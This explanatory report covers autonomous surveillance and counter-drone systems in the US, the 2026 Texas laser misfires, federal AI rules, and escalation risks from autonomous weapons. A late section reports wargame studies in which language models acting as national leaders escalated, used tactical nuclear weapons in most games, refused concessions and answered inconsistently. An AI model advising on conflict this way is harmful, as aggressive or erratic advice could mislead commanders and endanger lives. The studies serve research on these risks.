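In a country at peace, false alarms are usually a bigger problem than enemy deception, because nearly everyone a sensor observes is innocent. The law is also stricter than in war. Soldiers may attack an enemy combatant who poses no immediate danger, but American police may use deadly force only against someone who threatens serious harm. Privacy law limits what agencies may record, and counter-drone weapons have to operate in airspace that airliners also use.

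### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a sensor near a city tracks 10,000 flying objects in a month, and 10 of them are hostile. The sensor flags 99 per cent of the hostile objects and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. That makes about 10 real alarms (0.99 × 10) and about 100 false ones (0.01 × 9,990), so the chance that any one alarm is real is:

9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 99.9) ≈ 9 per cent

A system that acted on every alarm without human confirmation would be wrong about nine times in ten. The result depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all tracks that are hostile. The same sensor performs very differently as that share rises:

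| Hostile tracks in 10,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 92% |

An army could test a sensor in conditions like those in the last row, find that it was nearly always right, and then lend it to a police force in a city where conditions are like those in the first row.

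Hostile drones make up a larger share of drones near the Mexican border than in most places. Officials told Congress that they detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the border in the last six months of 2024, or about 4,500 a month, according to OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). C4ISRNET's *US military eyes high energy laser dome for domestic air defense* (2026) reports that 1,000 cartel drones cross the border each month. If the two figures are comparable, more than a fifth of the drones near the border are hostile, and about 96 per cent of the example sensor's alarms would be real. But a sensor also picks up birds and balloons. If it tracked 100,000 of those a month and wrongly flagged 1 per cent, only about half of its alarms would be real.

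People raise false alarms too. In late 2024, after reports of mysterious drones over New Jersey, the FBI received more than 5,000 tips, which produced about 100 leads. Investigators concluded that most sightings were authorised drones or misidentified objects such as ordinary aircraft.

Engineers can reduce false alarms. In the 10,000-track example, half the alarms would be real if the sensor wrongly flagged 1 innocent object in 1,000, rising to 99 per cent if it wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300,000 innocent tracks without a false alarm to support that lower rate. This is far more practical than testing a weapon to the same standard, because innocent tracks are plentiful at home. Testers would still have to vary the places and seasons, and stage hostile flights to find out how many the sensor misses.

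A human check also helps. An operator who rejected 90 of the 100 false alarms and approved all 10 real ones would raise the share of correct actions from 9 to 50 per cent. But an operator who sees ten false alarms for every real one may start to ignore all alarms, which is the opposite of automation bias.

Acting on doubtful alarms can make sense if mistakes do little harm. With ten false alarms for each real one, automatic action does more good than harm only if stopping a hostile drone prevents more than ten times the damage an average mistake causes. Forcing a hobbyist's drone to land might pass that test at a crowded stadium, but firing a gun over the crowd would not. The harm from jamming falls between the two, since it can disrupt the radars, communications and satellite navigation of passing airliners, as Vincent reports in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising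 civilian safety* (2026).

### What border towers do by themselves

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security, operates surveillance towers along the country's borders. An autonomous tower classifies what its radar and camera detect, day and night, and alerts an agent. Some new models can run image recognition on the tower itself, according to Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026).

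People still decide whether to send a patrol, and whether to stop, search or arrest anyone. Their judgment also matters legally, because a court would be unlikely to accept an alert that is right 9 per cent of the time as sufficient grounds for an arrest. But the tower filters out detections without human review, so agents may never see a person it has mislabelled as an animal.

GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that CBP plans to expand its network to about 2,300 towers by March 2034, all with autonomous functions. It gives the number in service as 803 in one place and 830 in another. Nearly 1,500 of the planned total would be new long-range towers on coasts and near water. The programme has had no approved plan for cost, schedule and performance since DHS created it in 2022.

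CBP's three main performance requirements for the towers cover detection, availability and data transmission. Existing towers meet all three, but tests of future ones had not begun when GAO did its review. None of the requirements limits false alarms, and GAO gives no error rate. CBP's commissioner, Rodney Scott, told lawmakers this year that four suppliers had passed an "autonomy test" and would face a second round, according to FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border*. Agents and outside validators take part in the tests, but no scores appear to be public.

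The best-known measurement of false alarms comes from *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (2005), in which the department's inspector general found that over 90 per cent of responses to sensor alerts led agents to something other than illegal crossings, such as local traffic or animals. Those were mostly buried sensors that could not tell people from animals. The figure therefore does not apply to a modern tower with a camera, but it does show that the base-rate problem occurs in practice.

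In an email quoted by Government Technology, CBP argues that the towers let agents concentrate on "enforcement, interdiction and humanitarian missions". GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026) found that the agency had struggled to hire the specialists who watch camera feeds on the 4,000-mile Canadian border. No realistic workforce could watch every camera all the time, so some filtering is unavoidable. This is a reason to automate the watching, but it doesn't show that the present software does it well. According to TechRadar's *US border surveillance towers face significant operational failures*, GAO criticised the Border Patrol in 2017 for failing to assess whether its technology improved security, and later reviews suggest little progress.

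CBP could measure both kinds of error at modest cost. Agents already learn which alerts were false by responding to them. To find missed people, the agency could have someone review a random sample of the detections the software discarded.

### Armed sentries in Korea and Israel

South Korea and Israel have paired guns with similar sensors. In 2010 South Korea tested Samsung Techwin's SGR-A1, a machine gun with cameras that can detect and track people, in the demilitarised zone that separates it from North Korea. A company spokesman said the gun could not fire automatically, although other accounts describe an automatic mode. Dodaam Systems, another South Korean manufacturer, told the BBC in 2015 that the original version of its Super aEgis II gun could fire by itself, but that customers had all asked for safeguards. With these in place, an operator had to enter a password before the gun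 would shoot.

Israel installed remotely controlled machine guns along the Gaza border around 2008. Sensors alert an operator in a control room to a possible intruder, and the operator identifies the person and decides whether to shoot. There appears to be no public evidence that Israel lets these guns choose and kill people without human confirmation.

There are almost no civilians in the middle of the Korean zone, so anyone a sensor detects there is unusual, but that person might still be a defector trying to surrender. The land beside the Gaza fence has at various times held farmers and protesters as well as fighters. In either place, a sensor may correctly recognise a person without establishing their intent, and a false alarm could kill someone, whereas in Texas it would waste an agent's time.

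Requiring human control also makes a gun dependent on its communications link. On 7 October 2023, Hamas drones dropped explosives on Israel's communications towers and remotely controlled guns, which helped Hamas fighters cross the border fence. An autonomous gun could have kept firing after losing its link, but not if it had been hit directly.

### Who may disable a drone

Destroying a drone is normally a federal crime in the United States, because the law counts it as an aircraft. Congress made an exception in 2016 (10 U.S.C. 130i) that lets the Pentagon protect certain military sites, and a 2018 law gives similar powers to the departments of Homeland Security and Justice. Their staff may track a threatening drone, take over its controls, seize it, or use reasonable force to destroy it. In December 2025 Congress extended such powers to more law enforcement agencies, including some state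 and local ones, if their officers are properly trained.

The laws authorise designated people to act but do not specifically address whether software may start the response. Directive 3000.09, which binds the Pentagon but not CBP or a county sheriff, partly addresses this question, although its exemption for supervised defences of staffed bases also applies at home.

The FBI bases its case for wide powers on the worst possible attack. Devin Kowalski, an assistant director, said in November that the bureau was planning for drones carrying explosives or biological or chemical weapons, and for an otherwise harmless drone that causes a stampede. A fast drone may leave less than a minute to respond. That justifies having trained people and equipment at a large event, but it is weaker support for automatic fire, because most drones near such an event probably belong to hobbyists, broadcasters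 or the police.

### The Texas laser incidents of February 2026

Two mistakes near El Paso, Texas, involved the Army Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser, a 20-kilowatt weapon mounted on a vehicle. It is a version of LOCUST, a system made by the defence company AV.

| | Near Fort Bliss, about 9 February | Fort Hancock, 25 February |
|---|---|---|
| Who fired | CBP staff | US troops |
| What officials said they saw | A Mexican cartel's drone | A "seemingly threatening" drone |
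| What it was | Probably a party balloon | A CBP drone |
| Effect on air traffic | El Paso's airport closed for several hours | A smaller closure that did not affect commercial flights |

Hegseth had approved temporarily transferring the laser to Homeland Security before the Fort Bliss incident, according to the Daily Herald's *US military used a laser to shoot down a Border Protection drone*. An official quoted in Fox News' *US military shot down party balloon near El Paso after suspecting drone* said CBP had control of the weapon when it hit the balloon. The Trump administration, however, maintained that cartel drones had entered American airspace, and the Associated Press reported that the laser had not hit a target. The balloon explanation is the best supported, but it comes from anonymous officials.

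The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees civil aviation safety, closed the airspace over El Paso late on 10 February. It set the closure for ten days but lifted it the next morning. Medical evacuation flights had to change course during the closure. CBP had used the laser without coordinating with the FAA, according to people familiar with the events.

At Fort Hancock the target really was a drone. A Pentagon official, citing an initial assessment, said CBP had not told the Pentagon it was flying one there. CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas* dates the strike to a Wednesday, the day before the FAA closed the airspace. The crew needed a list of friendly flights or a phone call, much as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had needed a link to its headquarters. A better image classifier would not have prevented the mistake, because an image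 of a drone doesn't show who owns it.

Automation seems to have played a limited part in the decisions to fire. LOCUST's software tracks a target and keeps the beam on it, and Seapower reports that it also uses machine learning to identify targets and choose where to aim. An operator then confirms the shot by pressing a "fire" button, as people apparently did both times. The software blocks the shot if the laser has not locked on to a target, if it is pointing towards a forbidden zone, or if any other check fails.

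What the operators saw is still unknown. If the screen labelled the balloon as a drone, the software contributed to the error and the case would be an example of automation bias. If it showed only an unidentified dot, the mistake was mainly human. The laser's recorded images and labels could settle this, but no agency appears to have released them. In March, Duckworth (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation subcommittee, asked three inspectors general to investigate the decisions, their legality and the risk to aircraft, but her letter does not specifically ask for the laser's records.

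Duckworth also challenged the Pentagon's reading of the law. Mark Ditlevson, a nominee for a senior Pentagon post, had told senators that the FAA did not need to approve the laser's use. She replied that the same statute requires the Pentagon and the FAA to assess the risk to the airspace first. Both points can be correct, since a duty to assess the risk jointly does not give the FAA a veto. The FAA complained that the Pentagon had not supplied the data for an assessment.

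### What changed after the incidents

In March the FAA and the Pentagon tested the laser at White Sands, New Mexico. They fired it at the grounded fuselage of a Boeing 767 for up to eight seconds at its maximum effective range, and it caused no structural damage. They also found that the automatic shutoff worked consistently. On 10 April the FAA (2026) announced that the system posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft. An agreement between the agencies allows pre-approved use under defined conditions, which reduces the need for sudden closures, according to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026).

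These tests addressed the danger to airliners but not the errors that caused the incidents, because a laser that is safe for a passing jet can still burn a balloon or a friendly drone. C4ISRNET noted that the agreement also did not appear to settle who has the final say when the military, CBP and the FAA all have authority over the same place.

The Army used the laser again in the Rio Grande Valley on 25 and 26 August and brought down three drones. Officials did not initially say whether the drones were over the United States or Mexico (Corpi, 2026, *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border*). By 7 September the total was 11, and military officials told CBS News that the number of drones probing that part of the border had fallen by about three-quarters. The laser may well have deterred some smugglers, but the comparison covers less than two weeks, and others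 may have moved to another stretch of the border. The count of 11 also does not show how many of the drones were hostile.

Hegseth then moved to speed up approvals. His directive of 28 September, which the Pentagon released on 2 October, covers defences at bases, critical infrastructure and other domestic sites. Vincent reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (2026) that it orders officials to treat delays in handling requests as operational risks and seeks to cut approval times for tested systems on military networks from months to days or weeks. A joint task force will collect technical data and hazard assessments for safety reviews, which could spare each base from repeating the same work.

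The corrected version, dated 5 November, mainly changed which lawyers handle legal reviews. It also requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to Vincent. The published accounts mention no change to who must approve a shot, and no matching duty to record the risk of acting too soon. Under this requirement, an office that delayed the El Paso laser until the FAA had its data would have had to report the delay.

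On 9 November five departments (Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice) announced an agreement on testing and using counter-drone systems. The FAA will review proposed systems quickly and may restrict airspace if it wants more protection. It had already used that power over El Paso, so the announcement does not show that the FAA can now stop a shot in advance. The departments did not publish the agreement.

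### Federal rules on domestic AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, set rules for their use of AI in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum classes AI as *high-impact* if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A system can qualify even when a person oversees the decision. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. They had a year to meet these requirements or stop using the systems that fell short, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive particular requirements.

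The test is hard to apply to a surveillance tower. CBP could argue that the software's alert is not a principal basis for a stop because an agent acts on the camera picture. That argument is convincing if the agent studies the picture, but weak if agents respond to every alert without checking it. It also does not cover people the software filters out, although a missed alert could matter greatly to someone dying of thirst in the desert.

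Homeland Security has a stricter rule, Directive 139-08 from January 2025, which forbids staff to use AI output as the sole basis for a law enforcement action. If disabling a drone counts as such an action, the rule would prevent CBP from letting software alone decide to fire. The department also publishes an inventory of its AI, which in December 2024 listed 158 active uses and classed 39 of them as affecting safety or rights. Outsiders can use the inventory to learn which systems exist and what they are for, but they would need error rates to judge whether the systems work.

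OMB's M-25-21 does not apply to AI in national security systems, which by law include equipment that is an integral part of a weapon, whichever agency operates it. A military laser operated by CBP might therefore fall outside OMB's rules because it is a weapon, and outside the Pentagon's directive because CBP is not part of the Pentagon. NSPM-11 sets general principles for national security AI, but it does not require a person to approve a shot. Congress or the White House could close the gap by requiring any agency that borrows a weapon to follow the lending agency's weapons rules.

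### Privacy when the machine is right

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, calls the towers indiscriminate because they can observe towns, school playgrounds and backyards. Better accuracy would not answer this objection, because a tower that labelled everyone correctly would still record people who are not suspected of anything. More accurate software could make this worse by letting an agency search months of video for one person's movements.

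Courts have sometimes accepted a similar argument away from the border. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore police programme that filmed much of the city from aircraft, because the footage let police reconstruct people's movements without a warrant. The government has broader powers at the border, so the ruling does not settle whether the towers are lawful. EFF also reports that GAO found basic privacy elements missing from the agency's policies for three border surveillance technologies.

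Correct detections can also have harmful side effects. In a 2019 study, the geographer Samuel Chambers and colleagues found that after the government built surveillance towers in southern Arizona, migrants' deaths shifted towards more remote and difficult terrain. This is a correlation, and other changes in enforcement may have contributed. CBP can reply that towers also help agents find people in distress.

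The agency could keep the towers and reduce the intrusion by programming cameras to black out homes and schools, and by deleting footage of people whom agents had no reason to stop. It would lose some evidence that investigators might later want, and a smuggler could hide in a blacked-out yard. Outside auditors would also need access to the settings, because residents can't tell what a tower records by looking at it.

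## Whether autonomous systems make escalation more likely

The laser that probably hit a party balloon near El Paso faced nothing that could shoot back. In a crisis between two armed states, another machine might return fire, and more machines might join in before any leader knew about the first shot. Neither state could rule this out by testing its own weapons, because the danger comes from how the rules governing both sides' weapons interact.

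### From a false detection to an exchange of fire

Suppose two rival navies, Blue and Red, keep uncrewed armed boats in a narrow strait during a dispute. Officers on both sides have switched their boats to automatic self-defence.

1. A Blue boat's software labels a flock of gulls as a low-flying drone, and the boat switches on the radar that aims its gun.
2. Two seconds later, a Red boat 9 km away detects the radar beam. Its rules treat such a beam as the start of an attack, so it launches a missile at the source.
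3. The missile flies at 300 metres a second and hits the Blue boat after 30 seconds. Other Blue boats calculate where it came from and fire back.
4. About 30 seconds later, one of their missiles hits the Red boat. Another hits a crewed Red patrol ship beside it and kills several sailors.

The whole exchange takes little more than a minute. Blue's leaders then learn that Red fired first, and Red's leaders learn that Blue aimed its weapons first and killed their sailors. Both reports are true. The only error was about the gulls, and the navies might have tested and approved the rules behind every later step.

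*AI and International Stability* (2021), from the American defence think tank CNAS, warns that small mistakes could grow in this way even if the machines work properly. CNAS wrote that no AI could understand a loose instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Language models now handle such guidance much better, but a boat that must react within two seconds would probably still follow fixed rules.

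Testing one side's system is not enough, because whether an exchange escalates depends on how both sides respond. Suppose Blue fires an average of *b* missiles for each one it receives, and Red fires *r*. Each full round multiplies the amount of fire by *b* × *r*. If *b* is 2 and *r* is 0.25, the amount of fire halves every round and the exchange soon stops. If *r* is 1, it doubles, and one missile becomes 64 after six rounds unless someone intervenes or the boats run out of missiles. Blue can measure *b*, but its simulations have to rely on a guess about *r*, which Red keeps secret and can change with a software update.

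Attempts to de-escalate may also fail. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), the defence researcher Burgess Laird notes that when a state reduces its attacks to signal restraint, an opponent's weapons programmed to exploit every opening may advance during the lull. He also imagines NATO swarms attacking air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, to help expel an invasion force. Russia's nuclear forces may depend on the same networks, so Moscow could mistake the attack for an attempt to disarm it.

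### How far the "flash crash" comparison holds

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators traced the crash to an investor selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows an index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor's program set its selling rate at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

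High-frequency traders' programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, which the selling program used to set its pace. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the program would increase its sales from 900 to 4,500, even if no new investor wanted to buy.

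The regulators' explanation of the 2010 flash crash is incomplete. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with fake orders, which American prosecutors said had contributed to the crash. A rival could also deliberately trigger a response from autonomous weapons.

Programs with reasonable rules can trigger each other, and this is the useful part of the comparison. The selling program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, much as the Red boat treated a radar beam as a sign of attack.

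But war is usually slower than electronic trading. Missiles take time to arrive and boats run out of ammunition, so leaders may have minutes to intervene where traders had seconds. Cyberattacks and jamming move at closer to the speed of electronic trading.

A more important difference is that a stock exchange can pause trading for everyone at once and cancel trades afterwards, whereas nobody has the authority to pause two navies or the power to undo the sinking of a ship. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the E-mini had fallen 5 per cent in four and a half minutes when the exchange's safeguard paused trading for five seconds, after which prices stabilised. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. A month after the crash, regulators approved a five-minute halt across all American markets for any share whose price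 moved 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

Each navy could build in its own pause, for instance by letting its boats shoot down incoming missiles automatically but requiring an officer's approval to fire at whatever launched them. Unlike a trading firm, which usually protects its money by stopping, a navy that pauses alone may lose its boats. A pause is therefore more attractive if both sides agree to it beforehand. CNAS points to the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised, among other things, not to aim weapons at each other's passing ships. A similar agreement could forbid autonomous boats to point targeting radars at each other. Each side could observe violations at sea without inspecting the other's software.

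### RAND's 2020 wargame

RAND based its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* on a wargame set in a future East Asia. The Chinese side let AI make many battlefield decisions but still had crews aboard much of its equipment. The United States and Japan left decisions to people and relied more on uncrewed equipment.

According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, China followed its AI's advice in the game and sent one destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The move baffled the Americans and failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank, and China shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths, and China fired missiles at their fleets. The game ended with the Americans considering an attack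 on China's aircraft carriers.

RAND concluded from a wargame that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In its account of the game, however, the turning points came more from misunderstanding, and from a belief that attacking uncrewed equipment carried little risk, than from machines exchanging fire before anyone could react. The game was a single exploratory exercise without real autonomous weapons, and other players might have chosen differently. It can suggest how a crisis might escalate but not how likely that is.

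The players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. During an exercise near disputed islands, the United States and Japan made their ships' missile defences fully autonomous, and China simply watched. In a real crisis, a rival might not be able to tell which setting a ship was using.

### What language models do in simulated crises

In these simulated crises, language models choose actions for national leaders, whereas the software in a drone labels images and steers. The studies therefore do not measure how deployed weapons behave. Their results are more relevant to AI agents that suggest options to commanders, though a real commander could reject the advice.

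*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) established the design that later studies followed. In each simulation, eight copies of one language model each ran an invented country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 kinds of action that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five models tested showed some escalation, which was often hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now obsolete.

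Small changes to the set-up can have large effects on escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the game with a small model from the French company Mistral. Adding fewer than 50 words that asked the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and making its output less random cut the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. That conclusion rests on weak evidence, because they ran only one model, ten times under each condition, and did not measure whether the countries that escalated less achieved their aims. If such a short addition can reduce escalation this much, different wording might increase it.

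In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both players chose their actions at the same time, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

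At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer. When one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be a threat rather than a strike, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of those cases the game's accident rule had turned a less extreme choice into all-out war. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline, so a model that seems restrained in one test may behave very differently under time pressure.

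Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, and their design may explain much of the violence. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a crisis between two nuclear-armed states without giving the AI players goals. The players avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks began only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times, and their players could also write their own moves, so the experiment does not show why the results differ from Payne's.

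Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that language models escalate in wargames because of their training data, since published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats far more than accepting defeat. They argue that these games provide evidence about language models but little about wars between people. Studies that compare models with people are rarer. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with 107 national security experts in a US–China wargame and found that the models could be more aggressive.

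*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found less violent behaviour. It put many variations of 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 per cent of the time. The model that chose to use them most often did so in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

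Part of the gap between this figure and Payne's 95 per cent arises because this figure is a share of decisions and Payne's is a share of games. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both players. If each decision had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include nuclear use at least once. The rest of the gap may come from deadlines, the pressure to win and opponents who respond.

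Inconsistency may be the more troubling finding for assurance. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Two officers who asked such a model the same question a minute apart could get different advice.

### When machines might make escalation less likely

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump prepared to strike back but called off the attack, saying that killing about 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He would probably have found it harder to hold back if an American crew had died.

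Using drones can still lead to people coming under fire. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone in its airspace and bombed the drone's control vehicle in Syria. Syrian air defences then shot down an Israeli fighter, whose crew ejected, and Israel responded with much wider strikes. RAND's wargame also escalated from uncrewed losses to involve a crewed submarine. Leaders may also take more risks with drones because no crew is aboard.

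According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND judged escalation less likely when people make the decisions and the forces exposed to attack are mostly machines. It considered the situation most dangerous when machines make the decisions and mostly people are exposed. The lower risk of escalation thus comes from keeping crews out of danger, which a remotely piloted drone does as well as an autonomous one.

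When close defence against missiles is too fast for human approval, automating it could make it more reliable and so reduce the pressure to attack. A country that expects to survive a first attack has less reason to strike first, and its leaders have more time to find out what happened. In April 2024 Israel and its partners intercepted nearly all of the more than 300 drones and missiles that Iran launched at Israel, and Israel's reply less than a week later was limited. The defence may have made a limited reply easier, but Washington was also urging restraint.

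A defence can become destabilising if it looks good enough to stop a rival's retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 partly for that reason. Fast autonomous attack forces are more clearly destabilising, because a state that fears losing its own forces within minutes has a reason to use them first. However, AI might reduce miscalculation, as CNAS suggests, by giving leaders better intelligence about a rival's strength, if that intelligence is accurate.

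### Human control of nuclear launch

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count some version of this commitment from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. Governments that disagree about almost every other use of military AI can accept this limit because a mistaken launch could destroy the country that launched.

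The commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions does not necessarily cover the information behind those decisions. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more. If software had combined that warning with other data into a confident summary, a leader might have kept full control of the launch and still acted on an error.

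States also have a reason to make nuclear retaliation look automatic. Payne cites experimental research suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system to allow retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders, though the system reportedly left the final step to duty officers.

Progress since the Lima statement has been uneven. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that a commission of experts recommended in September 2025 that states bar AI from authorising nuclear strikes. But at a summit in Spain in early 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed a declaration on responsible military AI, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel declined. The declaration covered much more than nuclear weapons, so refusing to sign it did not amount to abandoning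 the Lima commitment. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's guidance on the subject, but the Senate committee's draft defence bill would put a ban into law.

Verification remains a weakness. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty could distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same by measuring the neutrons it emitted. No comparable test exists for AI. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. A government could show foreign officers that its launch crews must turn keys by hand, but this would not rule out a program that could bypass them. Each state must rely mainly on its rivals' strong wish to avoid launching by mistake.
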